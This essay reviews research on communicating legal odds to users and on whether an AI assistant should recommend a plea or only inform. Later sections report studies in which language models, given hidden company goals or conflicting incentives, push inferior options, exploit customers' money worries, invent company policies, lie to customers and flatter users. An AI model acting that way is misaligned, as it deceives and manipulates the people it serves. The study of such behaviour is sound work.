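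Much of the evidence on such wordings comes from medicine. The Making Numbers Meaningful project reviewed experiments published up to 2020 and rated the evidence for each comparison from strong to insufficient. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) reports 466 findings on how formats affect what people think and decide. Part 1 (2025) covers 218 findings on whether people can find, remember and compare the numbers.

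### Percentages and counts

Doctors are often advised to present probabilities as counts rather than percentages. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, a 2026 clinical review, says people consistently understand "X out of 100 people like you" more easily than a percentage. The evidence for a single probability is weaker than the review suggests. Ancker and colleagues found five usable comparisons of percentages with counts out of 100 or 1,000, and the format did not change how large the chance seemed in any of them. Two studies of memory and comprehension reached opposite conclusions about which format worked better. Counts may help more when people have to combine several probabilities, as in the earlier calculation of what an 18-month offer reveals.

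Counts also make clear which group a figure describes. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write patient decision aids, criticises the sentence "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" because readers can't tell whose chance it is. The sentence "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes" names the group. An assistant can present a base rate in the same form, such as "Of every 100 federal defendants who went to trial last year, about 88 were convicted."

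Suppose an AI advisor estimates a 45% chance of conviction by combining a base rate with a judgement about how much a witness's changed story matters. It would be untrue to say that "45 of 100 similar cases end in conviction", because nobody counted 100 similar cases. A percentage is more honest here because it does not suggest a count.

An assistant should avoid odds in the form "1 in 8". Ancker and colleagues report strong evidence that people perceive a chance as larger in this form than as a percentage or a count out of 100. A defendant might therefore find "a 1 in 8 chance of acquittal" more encouraging than "12%", although the two are almost the same. The assistant should also avoid decimals, because in one large experiment people remembered whole percentages best and trusted figures less when they had two or more decimal places.

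### Words such as "likely"

Lawyers often state odds in words. *What's a "likely" legal outcome?*, from the University of Virginia's law school, describes a lawyer who thinks a client has about a two-thirds chance of winning and writes "You'll likely win". The client may take that to mean quite different odds. Fore (2019), in *A Court Would Likely (60-75%) Find*, proposes giving such words fixed meanings, such as 60% to 75% for "likely".

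Balance Legal Capital, a company that funds lawsuits, surveyed how people interpret phrases such as "good prospects". A lawyer might use that phrase to mean 55%, while the client could take it to mean 73%. People who receive legal advice generally attached higher percentages to the phrases than solicitors and barristers did. The survey is the company's own, but direct evidence from disputes is rare. If a defendant with a 55% chance of acquittal understood "good prospects" as 73%, the expected sentence at trial would seem to be 13 months instead of 21.6, and the defendant would refuse the 18-month offer.

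*Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a 2021 review of 33 studies covering 145 terms, found similar variation in health research, where people interpreted the same term very differently. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* notes that one person may read "likely" as at least 50% and another as at least 75%.

Words can also bias readers in one direction. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) combined ten randomised trials and found that people thought side effects were more probable when they read words instead of numbers. One reason is that European regulators use "common" for chances between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, which is far lower than most people expect. The error may be reversed at high probabilities. Studies of climate reports, summarised in the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on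 Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, found that people overestimate low probabilities and underestimate high ones when these are given in words. So a borrower who reads that ignoring a debt suit makes losing "very likely" may still underestimate the risk.

Defining the words in a separate table doesn't solve the problem. EFSA reports that giving readers a table improved consistency only slightly, and *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) notes that readers often ignore such guidelines. If an assistant does use one of these words, it should put the number beside it.

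Word choice can also amount to advice. "There is a real chance of acquittal" and "acquittal is far from certain" could both describe a 55% chance of acquittal, but the first encourages the defendant to go to trial and the second to take the plea.

### Ranges

A range shows the user how uncertain the estimate is, but it may be harder to use than a single figure. In one experiment that Ancker and colleagues rated highly credible, people answered questions about a treatment more accurately when they saw one percentage than when they saw a range and had to report its maximum. It is unclear whether showing uncertainty also makes an event seem more likely or more worrying. Five of 12 findings showed that it did, and the other seven showed no difference.

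In the plea example, an assistant should still give the range after its best estimate of 45%, because the range runs from 30% to 60% and so includes the break-even probability. A defendant who saw only the 45% would think the arithmetic clearly favoured the offer. With only the range, a hopeful defendant could fix on 30% and a frightened one on 60%.

### Pictures and decision trees

An icon array shows a group of people as, say, 100 small figures, with colour marking those who experience an outcome. It should show the whole group, because Ancker and colleagues report strong evidence that a chance looks larger when people see only the coloured figures. Adding a full picture to a count does not change how large the chance seems, though it may help people see which of two chances is higher. In *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities*, Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker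 (2025) compare the project's findings with the 2021 recommendations for patient decision aids. They find strong support for pictures of the whole group, but agree with the recommendations that no single format is best for every purpose.

*Graphical Depiction of Statistical Information Improves Gambling-Related Judgments* (2019) provides some evidence that graphs also help outside medicine. Refusing an offer is more like gambling than like risking a side effect.

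In the plea example, however, a picture could mislead because it leaves out the length of the sentences. It would show 45 convictions and 55 acquittals, which makes a trial look like the better choice. A line between the 37th and 38th figures could mark the break-even point, but developers would have to test whether defendants understood it.

A decision tree shows the steps in a dispute as branches, with a probability on each. It adds little for a single verdict but can help when an earlier ruling affects the outcome. Suppose there is a 60% chance the judge will let the jury hear the witness's identification of the defendant. The chance of conviction would be 65% with the identification and 15% without it. The overall chance of conviction is then 0.60 × 65% + 0.40 × 15% = 45%.

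The tree shows that the ruling on the identification matters more than anything else in the case. If the judge admits the identification, the expected sentence at trial is 31.2 months and the defendant should take the 18-month offer. If the judge excludes it, the expected sentence is 7.2 months. The defendant should therefore try to keep the offer open until after the ruling.

Aaron and Brazil (2015), in *Shaking Decision Trees for Risks and Rewards*, recommend trees for showing how such steps affect each other, but warn that the probability on each branch must take account of what has already happened on that branch. Someone who multiplied the 60% by the overall 45% would get a 27% chance of conviction and wrongly refuse the offer. They also warn that people tend to trust a tree's precise result too much, and they advise trying several values for each important estimate. If the chance of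 the judge admitting the identification were 40% instead of 60%, the chance of conviction would be 35%, and refusing would look better.

Aaron and Brazil base their advice on legal practice, not experiments. Ancker and colleagues found one study that compared a flow chart of numbers with a plain list, and people were no better at identifying the larger chance with the flow chart. Aaron and Brazil worry that numbers on a decision tree draw attention away from consequences that have no number, such as a plaintiff's inability to pay the mortgage after losing.

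### Where the medical evidence may not apply

Many of the medical experiments concern small chances of side effects, while the chances that matter in a dispute are often between 30% and 70%. Most of the experiments measured how large a chance seemed to people or what they intended to do, and few recorded what they did. Medical percentages usually come from counts of patients, but legal forecasts rely heavily on judgement. A defendant must also interpret the odds while considering an opponent's offer, perhaps in jail and with a deadline the next morning.

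The finding that people disagree about what probability words mean is the most likely to apply here, because the survey of legal advice had similar results. The effects of different formats on decisions are much less certain, so developers should test them on people weighing realistic offers before relying on them.

### Describing the same odds as a gain or a loss

Framing means describing the same odds by the good outcome or by the bad one. A 45% chance of conviction is also a 55% chance of acquittal, if those are the only possible verdicts. Options can also be framed, as in a classic problem where Tversky and Kahneman described the same programme either as saving 200 of 600 people for certain or as letting 400 of them die for certain. As prospect theory predicts, people tend to prefer the programme to a gamble in the first version but prefer the gamble in the second. A prosecutor could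 similarly describe the plea offer as 18 months in prison or as a saving of 30 months.

In medicine, framing clearly affects how people see the odds. In all 11 findings that Ancker and colleagues reviewed on good events, such as a vaccine working, people thought the event was more likely when they read the chance of success instead of the chance of failure. There is also strong evidence that framing affects what people intend to do. They are more willing to choose a treatment when they read that 90% of patients survive than when they read that 10% die.

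*Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries* (2020) reports two randomised trials in which neither framing nor number format affected how well students and consumers understood summaries of medical research. These findings are consistent with the results on choice, because someone can understand both versions and still find one more attractive.

*Behavioral Economics and Framing Effects in Guilty Pleas* (2021) tested framing in an experiment that gave 501 criminal justice students two scenarios describing a plea as a gain, as a loss or neutrally. Describing it as a gain made innocent participants more likely to plead guilty and guilty ones less likely to. Prospect theory predicts the first result but not the second. Students imagining a plea risk nothing, so the size of the effect could be very different for real defendants. Still, an assistant that described the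 18-month offer as "saving 30 months" might push innocent people towards a conviction. That description would also be misleading, because they save that time only if a court would have convicted them.

The obvious remedy is to state both the chance of a good outcome and the chance of a bad one, but few medical materials do. Of the 198 decision aids reviewed in *How Inclusive Are Patient Decision Aids for People with Limited Health Literacy?* (2024), only 10 framed the same information both positively and negatively, and another 66 used only negative framing.

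### How framing changes an assistant's advice

Users also frame the odds when they ask for advice. One defendant might write that her lawyer gives her a 55% chance of acquittal, and another that his lawyer gives him a 45% chance of conviction. An assistant should treat these as the same information.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, tested whether language models do this. They wrote 240 scenarios, 60 each on health, finance, education or careers, and legal or consumer rights. In one, the user is thinking of signing a settlement in a workplace dispute. Each scenario had four versions, with a 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% chance of a good outcome. The researchers wrote each version with a neutral wording, a gain wording ("a 60% chance that it will lead to a favorable legal outcome") and a loss wording (a 40% chance that it won't), for a total of 2,880 prompts.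 They asked seven models to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain" and to rate the risk of the proposed action.

The recommendation differed between the gain and loss versions in 2,153 of 6,644 complete groups (32.4%). It switched between "yes" and "no" in only 42 groups (0.63% of all groups). In the remaining changes (98.1%), one of the two answers was "uncertain". In about 92% of the changes, the loss wording made the model one step less favourable to the action, moving its answer from "uncertain" to "no" (1,301 groups) or from "yes" to "uncertain" (681 groups).

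These changes matter even though direct reversals were rare, because a user who might look for more information after reading "uncertain" may stop after reading "no". Three people compared 140 pairs of answers without knowing which wording had produced them. They judged that answers to the loss versions made the action seem riskier and gave more direct guidance.

GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, did worst, changing its recommendation in 63% of groups. The other six models ranged from 22% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 33% for GPT-5, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 23%. Random variation between runs doesn't explain the effect. In a smaller test of three models with more conversational prompts, repeating the same prompt changed the recommendation in 7.1% of comparisons, while switching between gain and loss wording changed it in 34.3%.

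The prompts may have made the models more sensitive to wording than they would be in a real case. The settlement scenario, for example, gave no amounts, so a model could not calculate a break-even probability. "Uncertain" was often a sensible answer, and the wording may have decided cases that were already close. A plea offer that stated the possible sentences would give the model more concrete information to reason from. But many users leave out such details, and then the advice they get might depend on how they phrase the odds.

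### Putting the odds in a standard form

Zhang and colleagues tested two remedies on 32 scenarios they had set aside. The first replaced the user's statement of the odds with a standard sentence that gave both probabilities, such as a 60% chance of a positive outcome and a 40% chance of no positive outcome. The recommendation then changed in 6.7% of comparisons, down from 34.2%. The second kept the user's wording but told the model to work out both probabilities and ignore whether the question was phrased positively or negatively. The recommendation still changed in 22.8% of comparisons.

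The first result is not very surprising, because replacing the odds made the gain and loss versions of each scenario identical. Only randomness could then make the answers differ, and the remaining 6.7% is close to the 7.1% from repeating the same prompt. The comparison with the second remedy is more informative, because it shows that rewriting the odds works much better than asking the model to disregard the wording.

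The standard sentence also frames the odds, because it always puts the good outcome first. The study doesn't show whether the advice would change if the bad outcome came first. Consistent advice can still be wrong, as Zhang and colleagues point out. If the true chance of conviction were 70%, it would not help the defendant to hear a mistaken estimate as both a 45% chance of conviction and a 55% chance of acquittal.

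Legal disputes often have more than two outcomes. If the jury could convict on a lesser charge, "a 55% chance of avoiding the main charge" includes the chance of that lesser conviction, so the chance of acquittal is below 55%. The assistant should list every outcome with its probability and sentence, and check that the probabilities add up to 100%. It should show the user this list before giving advice, so the user can catch errors such as a chance of acquittal entered as a chance of conviction, which would reverse the estimate.

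### Models and people with more to read

More information about the options might also make the wording less important. In November 2026, Chandramouli and Gernand tested this with scenarios modelled on Tversky and Kahneman's problem (*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, 2026). Six models opened up to four of seven cards with further details, such as cost, timing and the worst case, then chose between a safe option and a gamble. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the safe option with gain wording than with loss wording.

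| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 3 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

The gap shrank for most models, though for GPT-4o-mini it was larger with four cards than with none. More information may not be the reason it shrank. Most of the details on the cards counted against the gamble, so they could push a model towards the safe option whatever the wording. The cards also described outcomes as both gains and losses, which may have worked like the standard sentence.

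The researchers also gave the original scenarios to 198 students. When students opened at most one card, they chose the safe option 69% of the time in the gain scenarios and 49% in the loss scenarios. When they opened more, there was no clear difference. However, the students chose how many cards to open, and they saw each topic in only one frame, with the gain scenarios always first. The results therefore don't show that reading more protects people from framing, or whether people or models are more easily swayed.

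All six models answered without reasoning first. Chandramouli and Gernand note that an earlier comparison by Ge and colleagues found reasoning models largely unaffected by framing. But in the results on advice, the recommendations of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which can both reason before answering, changed in about a third of groups. Models may be more consistent when choosing between two fully described gambles than when advising someone who has given few details. Neither of these 2026 studies included the newest models, so a developer would have to measure the effect again in the model it uses.

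### Chance, thin evidence and doubt about the law

Even if the 45% estimate were exactly right, the defendant would serve either 48 months or none. More research can't remove that uncertainty, and the defendant has to decide how much of it to accept.

The range of 30% to 60%, by contrast, comes from limited evidence about how much the witness's changed story matters, and the evidence file might narrow it.

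The assistant may also be unsure about the law, such as whether a conviction would bring 48 months or 36. At 36 months, the break-even probability is 18/36, or 50%, so a 45% chance of conviction would favour a trial over the offer. A lawyer might settle which sentence applies in a few minutes. The assistant shouldn't widen the 30% to 60% range to cover its doubt about the sentence, because that range describes only the chance of conviction.

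If an assistant merged all this into "it could go either way and I can't be certain", the user wouldn't know whether to ask for the file, call a lawyer or decide. General disclaimers seem to have little effect. Ancker and colleagues report three findings, from two papers, on adding explanations such as "we cannot predict the future of any one person", and none showed an effect on how large the chance seemed or how people felt about it.

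Specific explanations are better, but people still find them difficult. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* (2025) reports randomised trials in which adults read about a study of glasses. Describing the certainty of the evidence in plain language helped more than saying nothing, although most participants still misjudged it. A margin of error helped a minority interpret the statistical uncertainty, but it also made the evidence as a whole seem less certain. A defendant who sees "30% to 60%" might likewise dismiss the whole answer, including the break-even calculation, which doesn't depend on the forecast. The assistant should therefore explain what the range applies to and why it is wide.

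### A model answer

For the plea example, an assistant could write:

> I estimate a 45% chance of conviction at trial and a 55% chance of acquittal. Conviction would mean about 48 months in prison, and acquittal none. Counting only average prison time, the 18-month offer is better if the chance of conviction is above about 38%. My estimate is above that, but anything from 30% to 60% is plausible, because I can't tell how much the witness's changed story will matter. The evidence file might narrow that range, and you could ask whether the offer would stay open while you read it. I'm also not sure 48 months is the right sentence for this charge, and a shorter one would favour trial, so I suggest checking with a lawyer. What would you lose in four years away that you wouldn't lose in 18 months?

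The first sentence gives both probabilities so that the user doesn't see only the hopeful or the frightening one. Conviction comes first because the break-even figure is also a chance of conviction, though this order could make the trial seem riskier. The answer uses percentages because there are no 100 similar cases to count, and it avoids "likely" because the user might read it as anything from 50% to 75% or more.

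The second sentence gives the two possible results of a trial. It leaves out the expected sentence of 21.6 months, which a user could easily mistake for a likely sentence. It also describes the offer as 18 months in prison rather than as a saving of 30 months. The break-even figure is rounded to 38% because nobody can estimate the chance of conviction to half a percentage point.

The advisor gives its best estimate first, then the range, the reason for the range, and a step that might narrow it. It suggests asking about the deadline because the prosecutor could withdraw the offer while the defendant waits for the file. In a separate paragraph, it explains its doubt about the sentence, including which way a mistake would change the comparison and who could correct it.

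The answer contains no stories about other defendants. Ancker and colleagues report moderate evidence that anecdotes about a bad outcome make it seem more likely. For example, this defendant would learn nothing about the witness from Weldon Angelos's 55-year sentence, and could accept the plea offer out of fear.

The closing question gauges the user's attitude to risk without presenting another gamble. A user who answers "not much" would find the trial more attractive, while one who names a heavy loss might prefer the certainty of 18 months.

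## Giving a recommendation or only information

The model answer to the defendant comes close to a recommendation. The assistant never tells the defendant to accept the plea, but its estimate is above its break-even figure, so most readers would conclude that it favours accepting. Whether the assistant should say so outright depends on how a recommendation affects the person who hears it, and on whether leaving one out avoids influencing them.

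### What counts as steering

Steering means moving a person towards an option by means other than relevant information and their own stated aims. A fact is relevant if it could change the odds, the possible outcomes or how the person values them. If an assistant tells a defendant that the main witness has changed her story, and he then refuses an 18-month plea offer, the assistant has persuaded him with a relevant fact. Telling him that 97.7% of sentenced federal defendants pleaded guilty would be steering. The figure is true, but it reveals almost nothing about whether the offer is good, and it works mainly by making a refusal seem odd.

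To test for steering, researchers can keep the facts and the user's aims the same, change something that shouldn't matter, and see whether the advice changes. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, using 540 invented everyday decisions, including insurance, financial and legal ones. They first recorded which of two options each of 15 models recommended when it had no reason to favour either. They then instructed each model, in text hidden from the customer, to get the customer to choose the other option. The customer's situation had not changed, so any increase in support for that option came from the instruction.

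Jiang and colleagues also distinguish pushing an option from exploiting the customer. A reply exploits the customer when it uses something they disclosed, such as distress, as a reason to take the option or to pressure them to decide now. In one case, an airline customer with very little money asked whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without a hidden goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, it gave the customer's lack of money as a reason to accept it.

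An assistant can often legitimately mention a user's circumstances. A defendant's young daughter, for example, may be a good reason to accept an 18-month sentence instead of risking 48 months. But the assistant is manipulating the defendant if it would cite the daughter as a reason to accept the offer when a prosecutor is paying for the assistant, and as a reason to fight the charge when a defence firm is paying.

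This kind of comparison can miss a bias that stays the same whoever pays for the assistant. An assistant that nudged every user towards settling would give the same advice in both versions of the test. Researchers therefore also need to check whether the advice follows from the odds and the user's stated aims.

An assistant can steer through several channels, often without anyone intending it.

| Channel | Example in the plea case |
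|---|---|
| Order | The assistant describes the plea first and treats the trial as the alternative to it |
| Omission | It mentions the 48-month sentence but not the witness's changed story |
| Emphasis | It spends one sentence on acquittal and four paragraphs on prison |
| Default | It drafts a letter of acceptance unless the user objects |
| Repetition | It asks a user who has refused the offer, twice more, whether she is sure |
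| Agreement | It notices that the user hopes to go home and looks for reasons to plead guilty |

Some of these are unavoidable, since one option has to come first. Omission is probably the hardest for a user to notice. Without the changed story, the chance of conviction might look like the 88% base rate instead of 45%. The defendant who feared the first weeks in prison most had a break-even point of 50%, so this omission would make accepting the offer look better to her than refusing it. An answer should include any fact that could change the decision.

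### Four kinds of advice for accused students

Henderson and Levett (2018), in *Investigating Predictors of True and False Guilty Pleas*, tested how a recommendation affects people who believe they are in trouble. They accused 199 students of cheating on a test during a laboratory session. Some were guilty, because an actor posing as another participant had talked them into sharing answers, and the rest were innocent. Each student could either admit to cheating and accept a punishment of a zero for research participation and four weekend sessions of an ethics class, or take the case to a hearing before a student conduct committee.

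Before deciding, three-quarters of the students spoke by phone to a "student advocate", played by another actor. The advocate recommended a hearing, recommended pleading guilty, or described both options and said that neither was better. The remaining students had no adviser.

| Advice | Innocent students who pleaded guilty | Guilty students who pleaded guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Go to a hearing | 4% | 64% |
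| No adviser | 35% | 74% |
| Neutral information | 47% | 55% |
| Plead guilty | 58% | 91% |

Neutral information did not protect innocent students or help them choose differently from guilty ones. Almost half of the innocent students confessed to something they had not done, and they pleaded guilty nearly as often as the guilty students.

These results do not show that neutral information causes false pleas. Each group had only about 25 students. Among the innocent students, the group advised to go to a hearing differed significantly from the other three, but those three did not differ significantly from each other. The 12-point gap between neutral information and no adviser has a margin of error of about 26 points. The 4% figure represents one student, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 20%.

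The advocates also gave students different information. The one who recommended a hearing said there was a good chance that the committee would clear the student, and that its members were sympathetic in such cases. The neutral advocate said neither, but did warn that punishments after a hearing were typically harsher. A neutral adviser who had passed on the encouraging facts might also have prevented many of the false pleas, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the recommendation and how much from the relevant facts.

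On average, the students put their chance of being found guilty at 26% after advice to go to a hearing, 26% after neutral information and 33% after advice to plead guilty, and these differences were not significant. So the advice seems to have changed decisions without changing beliefs about the odds, which would suggest that the adviser's authority influenced the students. But they gave these estimates after the researchers had told them that the accusation was false, and they may have misremembered their earlier beliefs.

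The neutral advocate's script also contained an opinion, that neither option was better, which may be a poor assessment if the student is innocent and the evidence is thin. All three advocates said they were unsure of the student's chances, and none gave an estimate or a break-even point. The neutral group therefore received roughly what a cautious assistant would offer if it listed considerations and withheld its forecast. The experiment doesn't show how innocent people would respond to an assistant that also gave them the 45% estimate, the range and the break-even figure.

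Even the standard warning that refusing a plea offer leads to harsher punishment can be wrong. *A (Plea) Offer You Can Refuse* examines prosecutors' first offers in 23,000 Philadelphia felony cases from 2012 to 2017 and finds that the offers defendants rejected carried longer sentences, on average, than those defendants eventually received, even among those convicted at trial. Defendants may have rejected mainly the worst offers, so this doesn't mean that refusing is generally safe. But an assistant that presented a longer sentence as the usual result of refusing could have misled many people in Philadelphia while sounding balanced.

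Later experiments suggest that advice to refuse has more influence than advice to accept. In *Reject the Offer* (Henderson, Sutherland and Wilford, 2023), 106 people in one study and 282 in another played defendants in a computer simulation. In the larger study, participants rated their willingness to plead guilty before and after hearing from a lawyer. Those advised to accept the offer pleaded guilty more often than those advised to reject it. But advice to reject changed willingness more, mainly because it moved participants who had at first leaned towards pleading guilty.

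This could keep an innocent person from accepting a plea offer, but it also makes a wrong recommendation to refuse particularly dangerous. If the chance of conviction were really 90%, a defendant persuaded to refuse the 18-month offer would face an expected sentence of 43 months at trial.

### What defence lawyers do

Many lawyers avoid telling clients which option to choose. Wilford, DiFava and Henderson (2025), in *Demystifying the Plea Process*, asked American defence attorneys how they would convey their view of a plea offer. Of the 113 who answered, 54% were hesitant to recommend a decision and would focus on the pros and cons, 15% refused to recommend one, and 29% gave explicit recommendations. Those who refused mostly wanted to leave the choice to the client, who has to live with the result. One attorney who did recommend pleas said she told clients what she would tell her own brother,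 husband or son.

The percentages make these groups look more distinct than they are. One lawyer who preferred to lay out the pros and cons would still give an opinion if the client asked. Wilford and colleagues also suggest that weighing the pros and cons may be no different from recommending, because people are good at working out what a speaker means. For example, a client who hears ten minutes about the risks of trial and one minute about acquittal can tell which option the lawyer favors.

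The attorneys volunteered through email lists and personal contacts, and 60% worked in the Northeast, so the true national shares could be quite different. Their restraint is also easier to justify than an assistant's. They reported meeting each client nearly six times on average, for about 45 minutes each time. Those meetings give them a chance to notice that a client has misunderstood the offer, whereas an assistant may get a single message.

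Edkins (2010), in *Defense Attorney Plea Recommendations and Client Race*, proposes that African Americans receive harsher sentences than white Americans partly because of the plea bargains their lawyers recommend. A language model's recommendations could be similarly biased, which is another reason for caution about giving them. But withholding them would not remove the bias, because the model could also estimate a higher chance of conviction for a Black defendant than for a white one on the same evidence.

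### Whether AI advice changes decisions

The student experiment has no equivalent with an AI adviser, but several recent studies test how AI advice affects other choices. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Donations averaged £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

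This is weak evidence that AI advice has no effect. Average donations with and without AI advice differed by £4.60, with a margin of error of nearly £6, so the results are compatible with AI advice cutting donations by about £10. Choosing a donation is also unlike choosing a plea, because people know roughly how generous they want to be, whereas a defendant depends on the adviser for the odds and for what the options mean.

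The AI affirmed what the user planned to do in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisers. When the researchers asked the model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. But when it suggested an amount to a person, the average was about £37, almost the same as for the human advisers. The model apparently shifted its recommendation towards what users seemed willing to give. People also tended to rate advisers who agreed with them as less manipulative, so they may not notice when an adviser's agreement is influencing them.

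A chatbot that tends to agree with its users does not necessarily make their decisions worse. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people choices drawn from 30 tasks, such as investing money or forecasting share prices. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot. It offered 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people with opposite leanings ended up closer together if they had talked to the chatbot than if they had decided without it. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% had expected the chats to move them further apart.

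The chatbot probably brought people together because its useful information outweighed its flattery. In tasks with a correct answer, people who used it did slightly better. A version the researchers made more flattering brought people together less, though it didn't drive them further apart than having no chat. These findings are consistent with the unchanged average donation, because individuals can move towards the middle from both sides without changing the average.

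The results are far worse when an adviser has a hidden aim. Jiang and colleagues describe an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which advisers built on GPT-4o had such an aim. The odds that people would choose the inferior option rose five- to eightfold, yet people still rated the advisers as helpful.

People may also care more about an adviser's reasons than about its conclusion. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people and showed each person three AI advisers' answers to eight everyday dilemmas. The first adviser recommended the decision that the person's values favoured but gave reasons based on a competing value. The second reasoned from the person's values but recommended the opposite decision. The third matched the person's values in both its reasons and its recommendation. Participants chose the second adviser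 40% of the time, more often than either of the others.

An assistant can therefore disagree with users without driving them away, provided it starts from what they care about. But the design also shows that the same value can easily support opposite conclusions. An assistant could tell a father to accept a plea offer of 18 months so that he will see his daughter sooner, or to go to trial so that he might not have to leave her at all. Both arguments appeal to his values, and hearing only one could steer his decision.

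### Three policies

Under the first policy, the assistant gives the odds, the possible outcomes and the break-even point, but no recommendation. It leaves the choice to the defendant, who would serve any sentence. The policy also appeals to developers because they don't want one mistaken recommendation to reach thousands of defendants.

But an assistant that only informs still chooses which facts to include and how to present them, and it gives the user no stated view to challenge. The student experiment may have tested poor information, and a complete account with numbers may do better, but some users still won't be able to turn the numbers into a decision, and the next person they ask may be a cellmate or the prosecutor. Giving only information also doesn't prevent large-scale errors, since an understated chance of conviction would mislead thousands of defendants as badly as a wrong recommendation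 would.

Under the second policy, the assistant recommends an option only when the user asks. This suits people who just want the figures. Most users would still get a recommendation, since they probably came to find out whether to take the deal. Some would follow it because it sounds authoritative, without noticing that it assumes an attitude to risk they don't share. The assistant can reduce this danger by giving its reasoning first and stating the assumption, as in "If every month in prison is equally bad for you, I'd take the offer."

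That sentence is already an example of the third policy, a conditional recommendation. For the plea offer, a fuller version would be:

> If four years in prison would do you far more than twice the harm of 18 months, the offer is the better choice. If most of the harm, such as losing your job and your home, would come in the first few weeks, going to trial may be the better risk. If pleading guilty would mean admitting something you didn't do, that also counts against the offer.

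The last condition lets an innocent defendant use the advice without telling the assistant whether they committed the crime.

Conditional recommendations can also steer people. "If avoiding the worst outcome matters most to you, accept" seems to describe any sensible person, so on its own it is little more than advice to plead guilty. The assistant should pair it with an equally attractive condition for refusing, such as "If a better-than-even chance of no prison is worth the risk of four years to you, go to trial."

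Some people won't know which condition describes them, so the advice may help them no more than the neutral advocate's did. This is less likely if the conditions are concrete. A defendant can find out, for example, whether an employer would hold a job open. If the user still can't choose, the assistant should say which option is better on average and why that might not settle the choice.

The conditional policy seems the best of the three when the right choice depends on the user's aims, but it would be needlessly evasive when the choice is the same whatever those aims are. At a 45% chance of conviction, all three defendants should accept 12 months and refuse 30, despite their different attitudes to risk. The assistant can say this plainly, while allowing that a defendant may object to making a false confession. It should also tell a borrower unconditionally to respond to a debt suit. When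 the right choice depends on a missing fact, such as whether a debt buyer has its documents, the assistant should name that fact in the condition.

### When the other side supplies the assistant

These policies assume that the assistant works for the person asking. But an insurer may have a chatbot on its website, and a creditor may use one to negotiate repayments. In both cases, the company writes the chatbot's instructions, and customers can't see them.

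Many models follow a company's instruction to promote its preferred option, even against the customer's interest. Across the nine open-weight models that Jiang and colleagues tested, the share of replies pushing that option rose from 14% when the models had no goal to 54% when they had a plain instruction. It reached 69% when the instruction also promised points for success and told the model to consider what the customer feared. Google's Gemini models followed the plain instruction in 87% to 91% of replies. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol pushed the company's option in 2% of replies or fewer under every instruction.

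Twelve of the 15 models used customers' distress or money worries to support the company's goal. In the open-weight models, the plain instruction increased exploitation by 10 percentage points more when customers said money was extremely tight than when they said it was no problem. People facing debt suits or denied claims are likely to mention these worries. The study used single messages from invented customers and measured what the models wrote, so it doesn't show how many real people would give in.

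A company may not need to ask for this behaviour. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models as customer-service agents in eight areas, including health-insurance claims and debt collection. The researchers checked that a model knew what the customer was entitled to, then told it that the company would benefit from a different outcome. They did not tell it to lie, and they counted the false claims it made.

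GPT-5.5 told no lies, and Claude Opus 4.8 told almost none. Gemini 3.5 Flash lied in 36% to 39% of conversations and DeepSeek V4 Pro in more than half. Across all the lies the researchers analysed, including those told on instruction, the models most often invented a company policy in most areas. In debt collection, they relied more on coercion and false facts. A language model played the customers. Among the models that lied often, the lies succeeded about 18% of the time with distrustful customers and 58% with trusting ones. Real customers may react differently, but a patient who trusts an insurer's assistant is less able to catch an invented company policy.

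Telling a model whom it works for may affect its advice. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked eight mostly older or smaller models, all instructed to be objective, whether a fictional company should cut an investment. In some versions, the cut would help the chief executive earn a bonus. When the bonus was at stake, the recommended cut grew by 8.1% of the budget if the model reported to the chief executive and by 4.3% if it reported to an outside auditor.

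That difference is fairly weak evidence by itself, but a follow-up with four models supports it. The recommended cut grew by 12.2% of the budget when the bonus belonged to the model's supervisor, compared with 4.2% when the bonus belonged to another executive. Some changes to the instructions reduced the effect, but a general disclosure of the conflict did not eliminate it. An insurer therefore shouldn't assume that telling its assistant to "be objective" will remove the bias.

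Independent assistants can also involve conflicts of interest. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that a developer has such a conflict if it profits from keeping users engaged and also controls how the assistant responds to them. Correcting one flattering response does not remove the conflict, because the developer makes its next decision under the same incentive. The paper therefore calls for independent review of training and evaluation.

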